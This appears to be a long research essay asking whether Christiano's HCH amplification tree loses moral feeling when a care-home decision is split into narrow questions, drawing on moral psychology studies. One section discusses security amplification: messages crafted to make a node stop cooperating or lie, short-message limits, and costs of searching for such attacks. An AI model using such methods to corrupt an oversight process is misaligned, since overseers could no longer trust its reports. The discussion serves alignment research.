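In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom attacks empathy in particular, by which he means feeling what someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves others in the dark. People tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or similar to themselves. Empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people harmed, since nobody who hears of 2,000 deaths feels ten times worse than she would about 200.

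Bloom draws on an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Participants told to imagine how Sheri felt were more likely to move her than those told to stay objective. A node who receives a letter from one resident, and nothing from any dental patient, is in much the same position as the participants who imagined Sheri's feelings.

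Bloom instead proposes what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about people without sharing their feelings, and reasoning about how to help them. A tree of kind but unmoved nodes comes close to this. The nodes do have to be kind, because if none of them cared what happened to the residents or the patients, none would have a reason to add up the two groups' gains and losses.

In a paper also called *Against Empathy* (2011), the philosopher Jesse Prinz too complains that empathy is partial and easy to manipulate. He gives the example of jurors who go easier on a defendant who looks sad. He also thinks empathy is often unnecessary, because people condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it. Yet Prinz is a sentimentalist, who thinks moral judgments are based on emotions such as anger and guilt. He thinks anger does more than empathy to make people oppose injustice.

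The two would therefore disagree about a tree whose members felt no emotion. Both would accept that nobody in it was distressed by sharing the residents' fear, but Prinz would object if nobody could feel angry about the broken promise. The Sheri experiment provides no evidence about anger, and it doesn't show that empathy would still mislead someone who imagined every child's position in turn, as Adam Smith recommended.

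### What the disgust experiments measured

May doubts that emotions influence moral judgment as much as either side assumes. As a rationalist, he thinks moral judgments come mainly from reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. Someone watching the start of a film may unconsciously infer that two characters are a couple who have just had a fight. May thinks people make similar inferences about how much harm an act caused and whether the agent intended it, and that their feelings often follow from these judgments. For example, they feel much more compassion for a student who missed classes because of a car accident than for one who missed them because she left town with friends.

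Part of May's evidence comes from experiments on incidental emotion, meaning emotion unrelated to the case being judged. Researchers disgusted people with a foul smell, a bitter drink or a film clip of a filthy toilet, and then asked them how wrong various acts were. If this disgust made people judge more harshly, emotion would be influencing judgment by itself. Disgust suits this test better than anger because anger usually involves the thought that somebody has done something wrong.

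*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 studies of this question, 19 of them unpublished. Disgusted participants judged 0.11 standard deviations more harshly on average, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in judgments.

| Studies | Average effect of disgust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| 31 published | 0.17 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 |
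| Published, after correction for missing studies | −0.01 |

The gap between published and unpublished results suggests that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. A standard correction, which added ten hypothetical missing studies, removed the effect. Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high, since participants seated at a filthy desk may have been annoyed with the experimenter. Smells and tastes had a somewhat larger effect, but reading about or imagining something disgusting had almost none.

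These results concern only incidental emotion. Integral emotion comes from the case itself, like a reader's indignation when she learns about the promise. In a typical experiment, the disgusted group and the control group read about the same wrongful acts, so both could feel whatever those acts aroused. Comparing the groups therefore measures only the effect of the smell or the film. The experiments could have found nothing even if integral anger accounted for most of every participant's judgment. Landy and Goodwin acknowledge that unmeasured reactions such as anger may account for most of these judgments.

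Correlational studies find a stronger link. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments, with a correlation of 0.23. But this doesn't show that disgust makes people harsh, because harsh people may notice more to be disgusted by, as Landy and Goodwin point out about earlier findings of this kind.

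The disgust results weaken the case for using HCH to filter out noise. Incidental emotion is the clearest example of noise, but it appears to influence moral verdicts so little that removing it would hardly improve them. HCH might not even remove it, because if Hugh were in a bad mood when he was copied, every node would start in that mood.

Integral emotion could still matter on May's account, but only by changing what a person notices and infers. He imagines watching a video about Syrian refugees, feeling intense compassion, and realising that his country ought to take them in. The compassion makes him attend to suffering he had not fully recognised. May compares this to the surprise that makes a mathematician look again at an unexpected result. An HCH tree could do without the compassion if some node asked about the suffering anyway, which is close to Brady's view of emotions as alarms.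 The experiments need not trouble epistemic sentimentalists, because their claim is about justification. Kauppinen, in *What Is Sentimentalism?*, agrees with May that many claims about how far emotions cause moral judgments are overblown, but thinks May's findings are compatible with many of the main sentimentalist arguments.

### Emotions that learn

Singer treats emotional reactions as leftovers from an ancient environment. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, thinks they can change through learning. He starts from Hume, who described belief as a kind of feeling that projects past experience onto new cases and weakens when its predictions fail. Sympathy lets someone be moved by a harm she will never suffer, so she comes to approve of acts partly because they benefit people in general.

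Railton supports this with research on learning in animals and infants. Rats build a mental map of a maze. While they rest, their brains replay routes through it and sometimes construct short cuts they have never taken. If a rat reaches the end of one arm and doesn't hear the food tray open, activity in the map can spread down the other arm, and the rat turns back. Railton argues that people learn about each other in a similar way, by imagining outcomes and correcting their expectations. Infants already seem to evaluate people and actions in ways that don't depend on their own point of view. Even without an inborn moral faculty, general abilities like these could produce moral reactions that go beyond both instinct and the norms of a community.

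If Railton is right, an adult's unease about evicting frail people may draw on years of experience of what broken promises and lost homes do to people. She may be unable to list that experience when asked for her reasons. People who say they "just know" something is wrong might be in the same position, though this would not show that they are right.

But learning depends on feedback. The rat soon finds out whether there is food, while a person with a mistaken moral feeling may never discover the mistake, particularly if the people she harms are far away or cannot complain. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. May quotes his complaint that people apply emotional shortcuts to problems with which they have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". May replies that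 moral intuitions are more flexible than this suggests and change as people learn.

The care home case involves both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Most adults have been let down and know what it is like to depend on a home, so they have had many chances to learn about those harms. Hardly anyone has felt the combined effect of 40,000 slightly shorter waits. Greene and Railton could therefore agree that a reader's indignation about the promise deserves more trust than her lack of feeling about the patients.

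### Predictions for the care home

Singer and Bloom would expect someone who reads the whole file to keep the home open more often than the tree does, because the letters make the twelve residents more vivid than the patients. They could test this by changing details that should not matter, such as removing the residents' names and photographs or adding a touching letter from a patient. The reader's verdict might then change while the tree's stayed the same. They would count any such change as an error, and would also count it as an error if the reader gave more weight to a resident's pain than to equal pain in a patient.

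The tree can also make mistakes by utilitarian standards. If the city closes the home, people who hear that it broke a promise for life may stop trusting its other promises. No node in the original table is assigned to estimate this harm, and a utilitarian would say the tree had miscalculated if it left the harm out.

Sentimentalists such as Kauppinen would change details that do matter, such as whether the promise was openly conditional on funding from the start. If it was, a well-informed reader might be more willing to close the home. A tree that gave the same answer either way would be failing to respond to a wrong, which is the error they fear. They too distrust partial or badly informed feelings, so they would agree with Singer that a reader who changes her mind because of a photograph has made a mistake.

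May's view implies that the reader and the tree should mostly agree once they have the same facts and have drawn the same inferences. If they disagreed, he would look for a fact that the reader noticed but no subquestion covered, such as a resident's blindness, which would make an unfamiliar building dangerous for her. Adding that fact to the top node's subanswers should then make their verdicts agree. If the verdicts still differed when both sides had every relevant fact, feeling would become a more plausible explanation.

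## The view that the tree can keep or recover feeling

Defenders of amplification can accept that moral feelings are evidence and that narrow questions weaken those feelings, but still argue that HCH need not do without them. Their best starting point is something Christiano wrote about translation.

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano concedes that some human skills are lost when a task is divided. His example, which he credits to Wei Dai, is someone who has learned to translate by reading many English phrases alongside their French versions. She may be able to access this skill only by using it, so she cannot write it down for helpers who each see a few words. Christiano proposes dividing the task anyway, though the translations get worse because no translator sees a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the system may contain no knowledge of French and be able to offer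 only advice such as consulting a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

### Is indignation like translation?

Someone who becomes indignant while reading the care-home file has probably not gone through a checklist. If Railton is right that such reactions draw on experience people cannot list, she is in the same position as the translator, and can use that experience only by reading about the case and seeing how she reacts. A node who reads only a register of twelve names has the same experience but no chance to use it.

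May's account gives more reason for optimism about the tree. If indignation follows from quick inferences about harm and intention, different nodes could draw those inferences one at a time. One node could ask whether the city made a promise, another whether the residents gave up other homes because of it, and a third whether the officials know they would be breaking their word. The top node could then conclude that indignation would be apt, even if nobody felt any.

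Christiano thinks division can work even for vision, though people normally take in an image all at once. In a comment that Saunders quotes, he describes playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image contains. One debater might say that the image shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears, then defend the claim about the ears with a claim about the angle between two lines. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily, which suggests to him that a tree could classify images even if nobody in the tree sees a whole image.

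With a picture, though, anyone can check the result by looking, whereas someone has to read the file to find out whether the three questions about the promise captured everything that would have made a reader indignant.

### Borrowing a reaction

Christiano responds to his own concession by arguing that a system without a skill can learn to consult sources that have it. For example, a tree that can't understand French can still use a translator. He thinks the loss may be acceptable if the system learns a good policy for using outside information, including human expertise, and stores what it learns. The system would still have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks, but he hopes to separate that problem from training.

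To bring in moral feeling, the tree could send the whole care-home file to 20 people outside the tree and ask what troubled them. It could also collect readers' reactions to thousands of past cases and look for patterns. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which grew out of work with Christiano, describes a related idea. It aims for answers closer to those a person would give if she had learnt from all the data a machine-learning model has learnt from. The post calls this more a research proposal than an algorithm because serious questions remain open.

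One drawback of borrowing reactions is that decent people can differ a good deal in what makes them indignant, more than competent translators tend to differ about what a sentence means. Christiano's standard is the considered judgment of one person, Hugh, and 20 strangers may not feel as he would. The tree could ask the real Hugh to read the file, but he would soon run out of time if the tree handled thousands of moral questions.

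Wei Dai doubts that outside help solves the problem. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he extends his point about implicit knowledge to "corrigibility", by which he roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control. Being helpful requires a sense of what a request means and how to balance it against the user's morals and values. He suggests that people may store this sense much as a neural network stores knowledge in its weights, and can use it only when they see a whole request in context. Nodes that see only small pieces would then be too literal and might not realise it. Just as a person with a shallow grasp of a language often misses that a sentence is ambiguous, a node who feels no unease about the closure may see no reason to look for a more sensitive reader.

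The outside readers face the same choice as the nodes. If they read a lot of material, something in it may corrupt them, and the tree then learns from corrupted people. If they read only small pieces, they miss what the nodes missed.

Christiano replied that the objection was reasonable but not decisive. He saw no reason to expect a simple systematic error such as overconfidence, and said the system could admit ignorance or hand a question to another process. He also accepted that the result might be a world where "moral progress has slowed relative to other kinds of progress". He was aiming for an AI that could discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limited abilities.

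In the care-home case, such a tree might give the city its figures and the wording of the promise, and advise a councillor to read the letters before deciding. That would be useful, but the councillor would then supply the part of the judgment that the tree could not, so HCH would no longer completely specify Hugh's enlightened judgment.

### A day with the file

The most direct remedy inside the tree is to give the person at the top node the whole file and a day to read it. She could read letters from residents and patients, do something else for an hour, and come back to see whether her first reaction had lasted.

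It matters that one person gets the whole day. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes workers who have 15 minutes each and pass notes to their successors. Thirty-two of them add up to an eight-hour day, but nobody spends more than 15 minutes on the residents. In the idealised tree, the answers to the top node's subquestions arrive instantly. Real people take time to answer, so Ought considers stopping her clock while she waits, which would give her extra thinking time, or bringing in a new worker to continue from her notes. It prefers the new worker, although the switch destroys whatever internal state the first one had built up. If she had become angry on the residents' behalf, her successor would have only a note about it.

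A long budget has other drawbacks. The top node has the most influence, so a letter that misleads her does more damage than one that misleads a lower node. She would be like Batson's participants who imagined Sheri's feelings, except that she would make the final decision. The remedy also works only for cases that one person can take in. Nobody could read an adequate account of everyone affected by a national pension reform, for example.

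### A reader, some witnesses and an alarm

The top node could instead delegate the reading. Ought describes pointers, which a node can open to see what is inside or pass on unopened. The top node could pass a pointer to the file to another copy and ask, "Read all of this, then say what you feel and what makes you feel it." She would have to do this routinely, because if she feels no unease she may not think to ask. She would get back a written report, which may lose some of the feeling's force.

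The reader's reaction also depends on what someone put in the file. Twelve letters from residents and a table of waiting times would invite sympathy for one side only. Christiano points out that if an argument corrupts one copy of a person, showing it to ten copies produces ten corrupted copies. A letter that unduly sways one Hugh will probably sway ten, so asking more copies to read the same file would not help much. Giving one copy the patients' letters first and another a file without names or photographs would be more informative.

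Nodes could also hear from the residents and patients directly. This is difficult in practice because conversations change the people in them. A resident asked "How would you cope with losing your room?" learns that she may lose it. Ought contrasts such exchanges with looking something up in an encyclopedia, which many nodes can do without interfering with each other. One of its suggestions is to allow only one node at a time to talk to a person, so that several copies don't hold conflicting conversations with her.

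Testimony can reveal facts that no report contains, such as that two residents have eaten breakfast together every day for nine years. The tree can learn from it how the residents feel, but somebody still has to judge whether their resentment is justified, a task Smith gave to his impartial spectator. Testimony also favours people with a lot to lose, because few of the 40,000 patients would have much to say about a slightly shorter wait. Bloom would object that the tree had pointed the spotlight at the residents again.

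Another design is to stop the tree from combining its subanswers whenever a node feels strong unease, until someone has looked at the whole case. This would protect against a top node who ignores a warning. But it only works if somebody feels uneasy, and the node who counts twelve names has no reason to. Ought recognises that a tree can go wrong even when no single step looks like a mistake, because nobody sees the whole problem. It suggests a remedy called reflection, which lets a node inspect the tree, possibly including the questions above her own. The person counting names could then find out why anyone wanted the number. But Ought expects that nodes who each see only a small part of a large tree will find it hard to reason about the tree as a whole.

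False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose each node has an independent 1% chance of feeling strong unease on a harmless question. A tree of 100 nodes would stop on 63% of harmless questions, and a tree of 1,000 would stop on almost all of them. A milder rule would send the uneasy node's part of the work back for another look. This would suit a version of the tree that Ought describes, in which answers can be revised and a change to one marks those that depend on it as out of date.

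Even the milder rule protects some people more than others. An eviction is more likely to set off the alarm than a large number of slightly longer dental waits, so plans that visibly hurt a few people would get the most scrutiny. Sentimentalists might welcome this, but Singer would see it as building a bias into the procedure.

### Planning before dividing

The people in the tree could also ask how to approach the question before dividing it. In meta-execution, as Ought describes it, another tree of people works out each step that one person would otherwise decide alone. The people in this second tree might recognise that the city's question involves a promise to frail people, and recommend that someone read the letters before anyone adds up costs.

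This takes many more people. If planning each step took 50 nodes, a job of 100 steps would need 5,000 nodes for planning alone. The planners also see the details only as pointers, which they can open a little at a time, so they have to rely on general beliefs about which questions call for a reader. Most people believe that questions about broken promises do. Before he watched *Roots*, the utilitarian Fred saw no need to feel anything about slavery, so a planning tree of Freds would probably not have sent for a reader.

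A less demanding precaution is to word questions differently. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano recommends asking what to do given that a list of values is only a best guess. He warns against asking "What does the user want?" and then asking which behaviour is best according to those values. Suppose the first subanswer lists health, money and waiting times. A node who looks for the best option by that list may close the home without considering the promise. If she knows the list is a guess, she has a reason to ask what it leaves out. Christiano expects that a tree working this carefully throughout would need to be larger to perform as well.

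### What fits into ten words

Nearly all these designs require some node to read a lot, which conflicts with Christiano's plan to keep the tree secure by allowing only short messages. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible messages by about six, according to Saunders's conversion into English.

| Text | Words | Possible texts of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the set Christiano thought fairly safe | 10 | 10⁸ |
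| Message from the set he thought unsafe | 38 | 10³⁰ |
| Half-page letter from one resident | 150 | about 10¹²⁰ |
| Twelve such letters | 1,800 | about 10¹⁴⁴⁰ |

Ten people who together test two million messages a year would need 50 years to test 10⁸. Christiano guesses that looking for suspicious messages would find attacks between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling, which would cut the time to between three weeks and five years. For a half-page letter, a thousandfold reduction would still leave about 10¹¹⁷ texts to test.

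Christiano wants to limit the complexity of questions, and length is only a rough guide to complexity. He defines the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing questions at random, by any of a wide range of harmless methods, would come up with Q. A letter full of stock phrases is therefore simpler than its length suggests. But a resident's letter is often moving because of details that nobody would guess, for instance that she can find her way to the bathroom in the dark.

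A few words can provoke some feelings. The ten-word sentence "City evicts twelve frail residents it promised homes for life" could make a reader indignant. But it leaves out the patients and the reason for the closure, so the reader's indignation would not meet Kauppinen's conditions for trusting it. The sentence would also let the reader guess the original question, which the secure design is meant to prevent.

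Saunders adds that if the limit means a node can only receive messages from a small set, the builders could record a person's answer to every one of them and replace her with a lookup table. The table would feel nothing, but the person might have felt something as she answered, so it could preserve her reactions to thousands of ten-word texts. It could not contain a fresh reaction to the residents' letters.

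In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders hoped that careful preparation might make up for some of this. He suggested that researchers with plenty of time could train nodes to catch problems that an unprepared person would miss in 15 minutes. Wei Dai replied that people who worked this way would be "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm. A node trained to flag every broken promise to a frail person would do well on the cases her trainers had foreseen, but she would resemble Mr. Jaded, who still recognises rudeness though he no longer feels anything about it.

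### Keeping the reader apart

Christiano uses "attack" to mean messages that make a node stop cooperating, for example by being dishonest or withholding useful information. Most touching letters wouldn't do this, but indignation can give a node a motive to stop cooperating. If she learns that the city plans to evict people it promised to house, she may decide that it doesn't deserve honest help and exaggerate the medical risks of moving them. Her indignation might be good evidence that the plan is wrong, but it might also make her an unreliable source on everything else. Anyone who wanted to influence the decision would have good reason to write a letter that had this effect on her.

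A partial solution is to let one node read everything but restrict what she can send back. She might rate how troubled she is from 0 to 10 and choose one of 20 listed reasons. That allows only 220 different reports, far fewer than Christiano's safe limit, so no argument from the file could reach the top node through her. She could still send a false report, but the top node could compare it with one from a second reader who saw a different selection of letters.

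The top node would learn little from a report such as "9, broken promise", and nothing about why this promise matters more than others. The list of reasons would also have to be written before anyone read the file, so a reader like Fred, who discovers that his principles were wrong, might find nothing on the list that describes what he has noticed.

Saunders was unsure whether any compromise would be good enough. He thought nodes with a lot of information might be competent but open to corruption, while tightly restricted nodes might be trustworthy but not competent enough. He suggested that trees with well-informed nodes could be used for limited tasks for a limited time, until something more secure was available. The care home would be a reasonable candidate, since the file is short and the city can check who wrote the letters. A public service that accepted moral questions from anonymous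 users would be a much worse candidate.

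## Whether weaker feeling makes verdicts more aggregative

The argument about HCH assumes that the feelings missing from a tree would mostly have counted against aggregative verdicts. Nobody has tested this on a tree, but psychologists have studied people who feel unusually little because of brain damage or temperament, and people told by an experimenter to suppress their feelings. Many of these people are more willing than others to accept harming one person to save several. It is harder to tell whether they are also more inclined to add up gains and losses.

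### Feeling as a mark on an option

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain what such people lack. On this hypothesis, someone who considers an option gets a bodily feeling that reflects how similar options turned out before. A tightening stomach marks the option as bad before she has finished reasoning about it, so she may drop it or look at it more carefully. Damasio thought these markers depend on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain.

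The best-known evidence comes from a card game his research group used. Players draw from four decks, two of which bring large wins but even larger losses. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid those two. They also begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and this apparently starts before they can explain what is wrong with it. Players with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex don't show this response, and many keep choosing the bad decks.

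The main criticism is that healthy players may know which decks are bad. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more detailed questions, they found that players who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. The sweating might then result from that knowledge rather than guide the choice.

In either case, a marker must attach to an option. The node who counts names has no option to consider, but the top node is considering whether to close the home. If Damasio is right, her past experience might mark closing it as bad even though she has read only five short subanswers.

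### Six patients and fifty stories

Damasio and several colleagues later tested whether damage to this region changes moral judgment. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had the damage on both sides of the brain with 12 patients who had damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The six had suffered the damage as adults, and their general intelligence was mostly intact, but their skin barely responded to upsetting pictures. A psychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired.

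Everyone read 50 short stories and said whether they would do what each one proposed. Eighteen were not about morality, 11 were impersonal dilemmas, including a version of the switch case, and 21 were personal dilemmas, including a version of the footbridge. The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal stories. On the personal ones, the six patients approved of the proposed act more often than either comparison group.

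Koenigs and colleagues then sorted the personal stories by how much people disagreed about them. Eight were "low-conflict", because nearly everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. All six patients said no to all eight, including one in which a parent could abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The difference between the groups came entirely from the 13 "high-conflict" stories, such as one about smothering a baby to save a number of people. On these, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If healthy people approved half the time, the patients would approve about 82% of the time.

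In *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, Kahane and Shackel (2008) objected that many of the stories did not test utilitarianism. They had asked five moral philosophers to classify the stories, and fewer than half of the moral ones were found to offer a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. In a reply, Koenigs and colleagues reanalysed their data using this classification. The patients chose the utilitarian option 71% of the time, against 51% for healthy people and 49% for the other patients. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, the patients approved of the selfish act only 6% of the time, no more than the comparison groups did.

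As that last figure shows, these patients still rejected harm that served only themselves, so they are a better model for an unmoved node than someone who cares about nobody would be. The researchers suggest that the patients were relying on rules they had learned before the damage, both for increasing welfare and against harming people. A copy of Hugh would keep such rules too, even if a narrow question made him feel nothing.

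But the patients answered the impersonal stories like everyone else, and closing a care home looks impersonal by these standards, since nobody pushes or strikes a resident. The results might therefore suggest that an unmoved tree and a moved reader would agree about the home. However, the impersonal stories stirred little emotion. A separate group rated the emotional strength of the acts in them at 3.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.9 for the personal ones. A file full of residents' letters could make an impersonal decision very moving, and the study had few stories of that kind.

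### What else the damage changes

Six patients is a very small sample, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists two further studies in which patients with this damage were more willing to harm one person for the benefit of more. The review also describes an experiment that measured skin responses. Healthy people who reacted more strongly to a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm, while the patients endorsed it without first showing a reaction. Damasio's hypothesis would predict this result.

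Damage to a different region seems to have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people, and that their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. So across the two kinds of brain damage, weaker arousal goes with more willingness to accept the sacrifice.

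But ventromedial damage does more than weaken feeling. Patients also have trouble recognising other people's emotions and working out what they are thinking, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they tend to judge acts by their results and overlook intentions, so they misjudge both accidents and failed attempts to harm. Someone who overlooked intentions would see little difference between a city that knowingly breaks its promise and a city whose care home burns down, which would push her towards counting only gains and losses. But a healthy node who knows what the city intends can still take it into account, whatever she feels.

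Recent lesion studies have measured what patients do for other people instead of how they judge dilemmas. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 patients with ventromedial damage could rest or squeeze hard to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for someone else. When the reward was for someone else, they squeezed less hard and earned less than either comparison group. A utilitarian should work as readily for a stranger as for herself, so the damage doesn't seem to make people care more about the general good, however it affects their answers to trolley problems. Damage nearer the middle of the region made people less helpful, while damage towards the side made them more helpful than patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

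Some patients with this damage may not feel less. The 28 patients in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* rated their own empathy about as highly as the comparison groups rated theirs. But people may be poor judges of their own empathy, and it was a psychologist who rated Damasio's patients, drawing on interviews and reports from relatives.

People with a dementia that attacks the front of the brain often show shallow emotion and little empathy. In one study in the review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, 13 such patients gave more "utilitarian" answers than 19 healthy people to *low-conflict* personal dilemmas, the stories on which the six patients in the 2007 study had agreed with everyone else. Most people reject the harms in these stories out of hand, so accepting them looks more like a failure to see anything wrong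 than a concern for the greater number.

### Two reasons to stop refusing

Someone could start accepting sacrifices because she minds harming people less or because she cares more about the result. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma can't distinguish the two, because either change turns a "no" into a "yes". Process dissociation is a method for separating them. Researchers developed it to study memory, and *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) adapted it to moral dilemmas.

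The method uses pairs of stories. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) reproduces one pair, in which a mother carrying a child falls in front of a car and the driver, who cannot brake in time, can only swerve. In the "incongruent" version, the car would hit an old woman if it swerved, so reluctance to harm favours staying on course and concern for the outcome favours swerving. In the "congruent" version, it would hit a group of children, so both favour staying on course.

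The model assumes that concern for the outcome decides a person's answer with probability U. If it doesn't, reluctance to harm decides the answer with probability D. If neither does, she accepts the harm. This gives two equations for how often she refuses:

- Congruent stories: P(refuse) = U + (1 − U) × D
- Incongruent stories: P(refuse) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U. Dividing the incongruent refusals by 1 − U then gives D.

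Suppose Hugh refuses in 80% of congruent stories and 60% of incongruent ones. His U is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and his D is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. Imagine two altered versions of Hugh who each refuse in only 30% of incongruent stories.

| | Refuses, congruent | Refuses, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Hugh, less reluctant to harm | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.375 |
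| Hugh, more concerned about outcomes | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In an ordinary test made up of incongruent stories, both altered Hughs accept 70% of the sacrifices and look equally utilitarian. In the congruent stories, where the harm does more damage than it prevents, one Hugh now accepts half of the harms and the other accepts only a tenth, so only the second has become more concerned with the total.

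Experiments that change people's feelings mostly seem to produce the first kind of change. When Conway and Gawronski increased participants' empathy, D rose and U stayed the same. An experiment that Ludwig and colleagues describe comes closer to the situation in HCH. Healthy participants, with their knowledge and values intact, were told to suppress their emotional reactions. They had a lower D, and again U did not change. But they had to work at feeling less, while a node with a narrow question has no emotional reaction to suppress.

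Differences between people suggest the same thing. In *Why People with More Emotion Regulation Difficulties Made a More Deontological Judgment*, people who struggle to control their emotions had a higher D than people who control them easily, but about the same U. Women and men also differ on average in how they answer these dilemmas. In *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) attribute this difference to emotional responses to harm rather than to how people evaluate outcomes.

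Feeling can also increase concern for outcomes. Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, made either the harmful act or the bad outcome more upsetting. A more upsetting act raised D and lowered U, while a more upsetting outcome raised both. A tree that dulled all feeling might therefore weaken both its nodes' concern for dental patients and their reluctance to evict anyone, and the two changes could cancel out in their verdicts. If Hugh's D fell to 0.65 and his U to 0.08, he would still refuse about 60% of incongruent sacrifices, even though he cared less about everyone involved.

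These numbers depend on a model in which a person moved by neither consideration always accepts the harm, though in reality she might do nothing. Butterfill (2021) reports in *Lecture 09* that Gawronski and others later added a general preference for inaction to the model. Keeping people's minds busy had earlier seemed to reduce their concern for outcomes, but in the new analysis it only made them more inclined to do nothing. D is also an imperfect measure of feeling because, as Ludwig and colleagues note, it can reflect deliberate use of a moral principle. A calm node who believes in keeping promises might still score high on it.

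### Willing to harm, or concerned for everyone

Several studies have found that people with psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, give more "utilitarian" answers to sacrificial dilemmas, even though utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone's welfare. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) explain this by dividing utilitarianism into two parts. The negative part, instrumental harm, is the willingness to hurt innocent people when that serves the greater good. The positive part, impartial beneficence, is equal concern for everyone, even when it requires great personal sacrifice. Philosophical utilitarians accept both parts, but other people might accept only one.

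To measure them separately, the researchers had philosophers review 94 statements, tested most of them on 960 people, and kept nine. One of the four about instrumental harm is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. One of the five about impartial beneficence is that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. In a further sample of 282 people, scores on the two parts were almost unrelated (r = .14, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship).

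| Measure | Correlation with instrumental harm | Correlation with impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | .30 | .09 (not reliably above zero) |
| Empathic concern | −.16 | .33 |
| Feeling close to all humanity | −.19 | .33 |
| Share of an imagined $100 bonus given to charity | .03 (not reliably above zero) | .40 |

People who feel less for others are thus somewhat more willing to harm for the greater good, but noticeably less committed to the greater good itself. If low empathic concern had the same effects on nodes, the tree would evict the residents more readily and give less weight to the patients. Neither change amounts to giving each person's gains and losses their proper weight in a sum.

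Work on psychopathy supports this reading. Reynolds and Conway found that psychopathic traits were related to D but not to U. In a discussion hosted by Minds Online, Gawronski reported results from the newer model, which also measures people's preference for inaction. People high in psychopathy were less sensitive to both moral rules and consequences, and more willing to act regardless of either. He considered it misleading to call their judgments utilitarian. Kahane had argued more broadly in *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) that ordinary people's answers to these dilemmas don't share the essential features of a utilitarian outlook, and that commonsense moral ideas explain them better.

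Still, psychopathy is a poor model for HCH. Someone high in psychopathy may never have cared much about other people, whereas Hugh has cared about them all his life and only lacks feeling about the question in front of him. His explicit beliefs matter too. Among 81 people trained in moral philosophy, Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts of utilitarianism were closely correlated (r = .75). A tree of utilitarian philosophers would probably aggregate however much its members felt, and a tree of Kantians might refuse to aggregate even if they felt nothing. Weak feeling should make the most difference to copies of someone who has no settled moral theory and usually decides such cases by intuition.

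### How strongly concern predicts refusal

Empathic concern is sympathy for people in trouble, which questionnaires measure with items about feeling protective or soft-hearted. In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) collected three earlier estimates of its correlation with refusing to sacrifice one person for several: .17 among 194 people, .28 among 112 and .30 among 296. The average, weighted by sample size, is about .25, so empathic concern accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in people's answers.

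The relationship is real but weak, and many sympathetic people would make the sacrifice. It is also a relationship across different people, while the argument about HCH is about one person in two situations. Someone who is sympathetic by nature may have become more attached to rules against harm over the years, and would keep that attachment on a day when she felt nothing. If so, the correlations overestimate what Hugh would lose by being unmoved for an afternoon.

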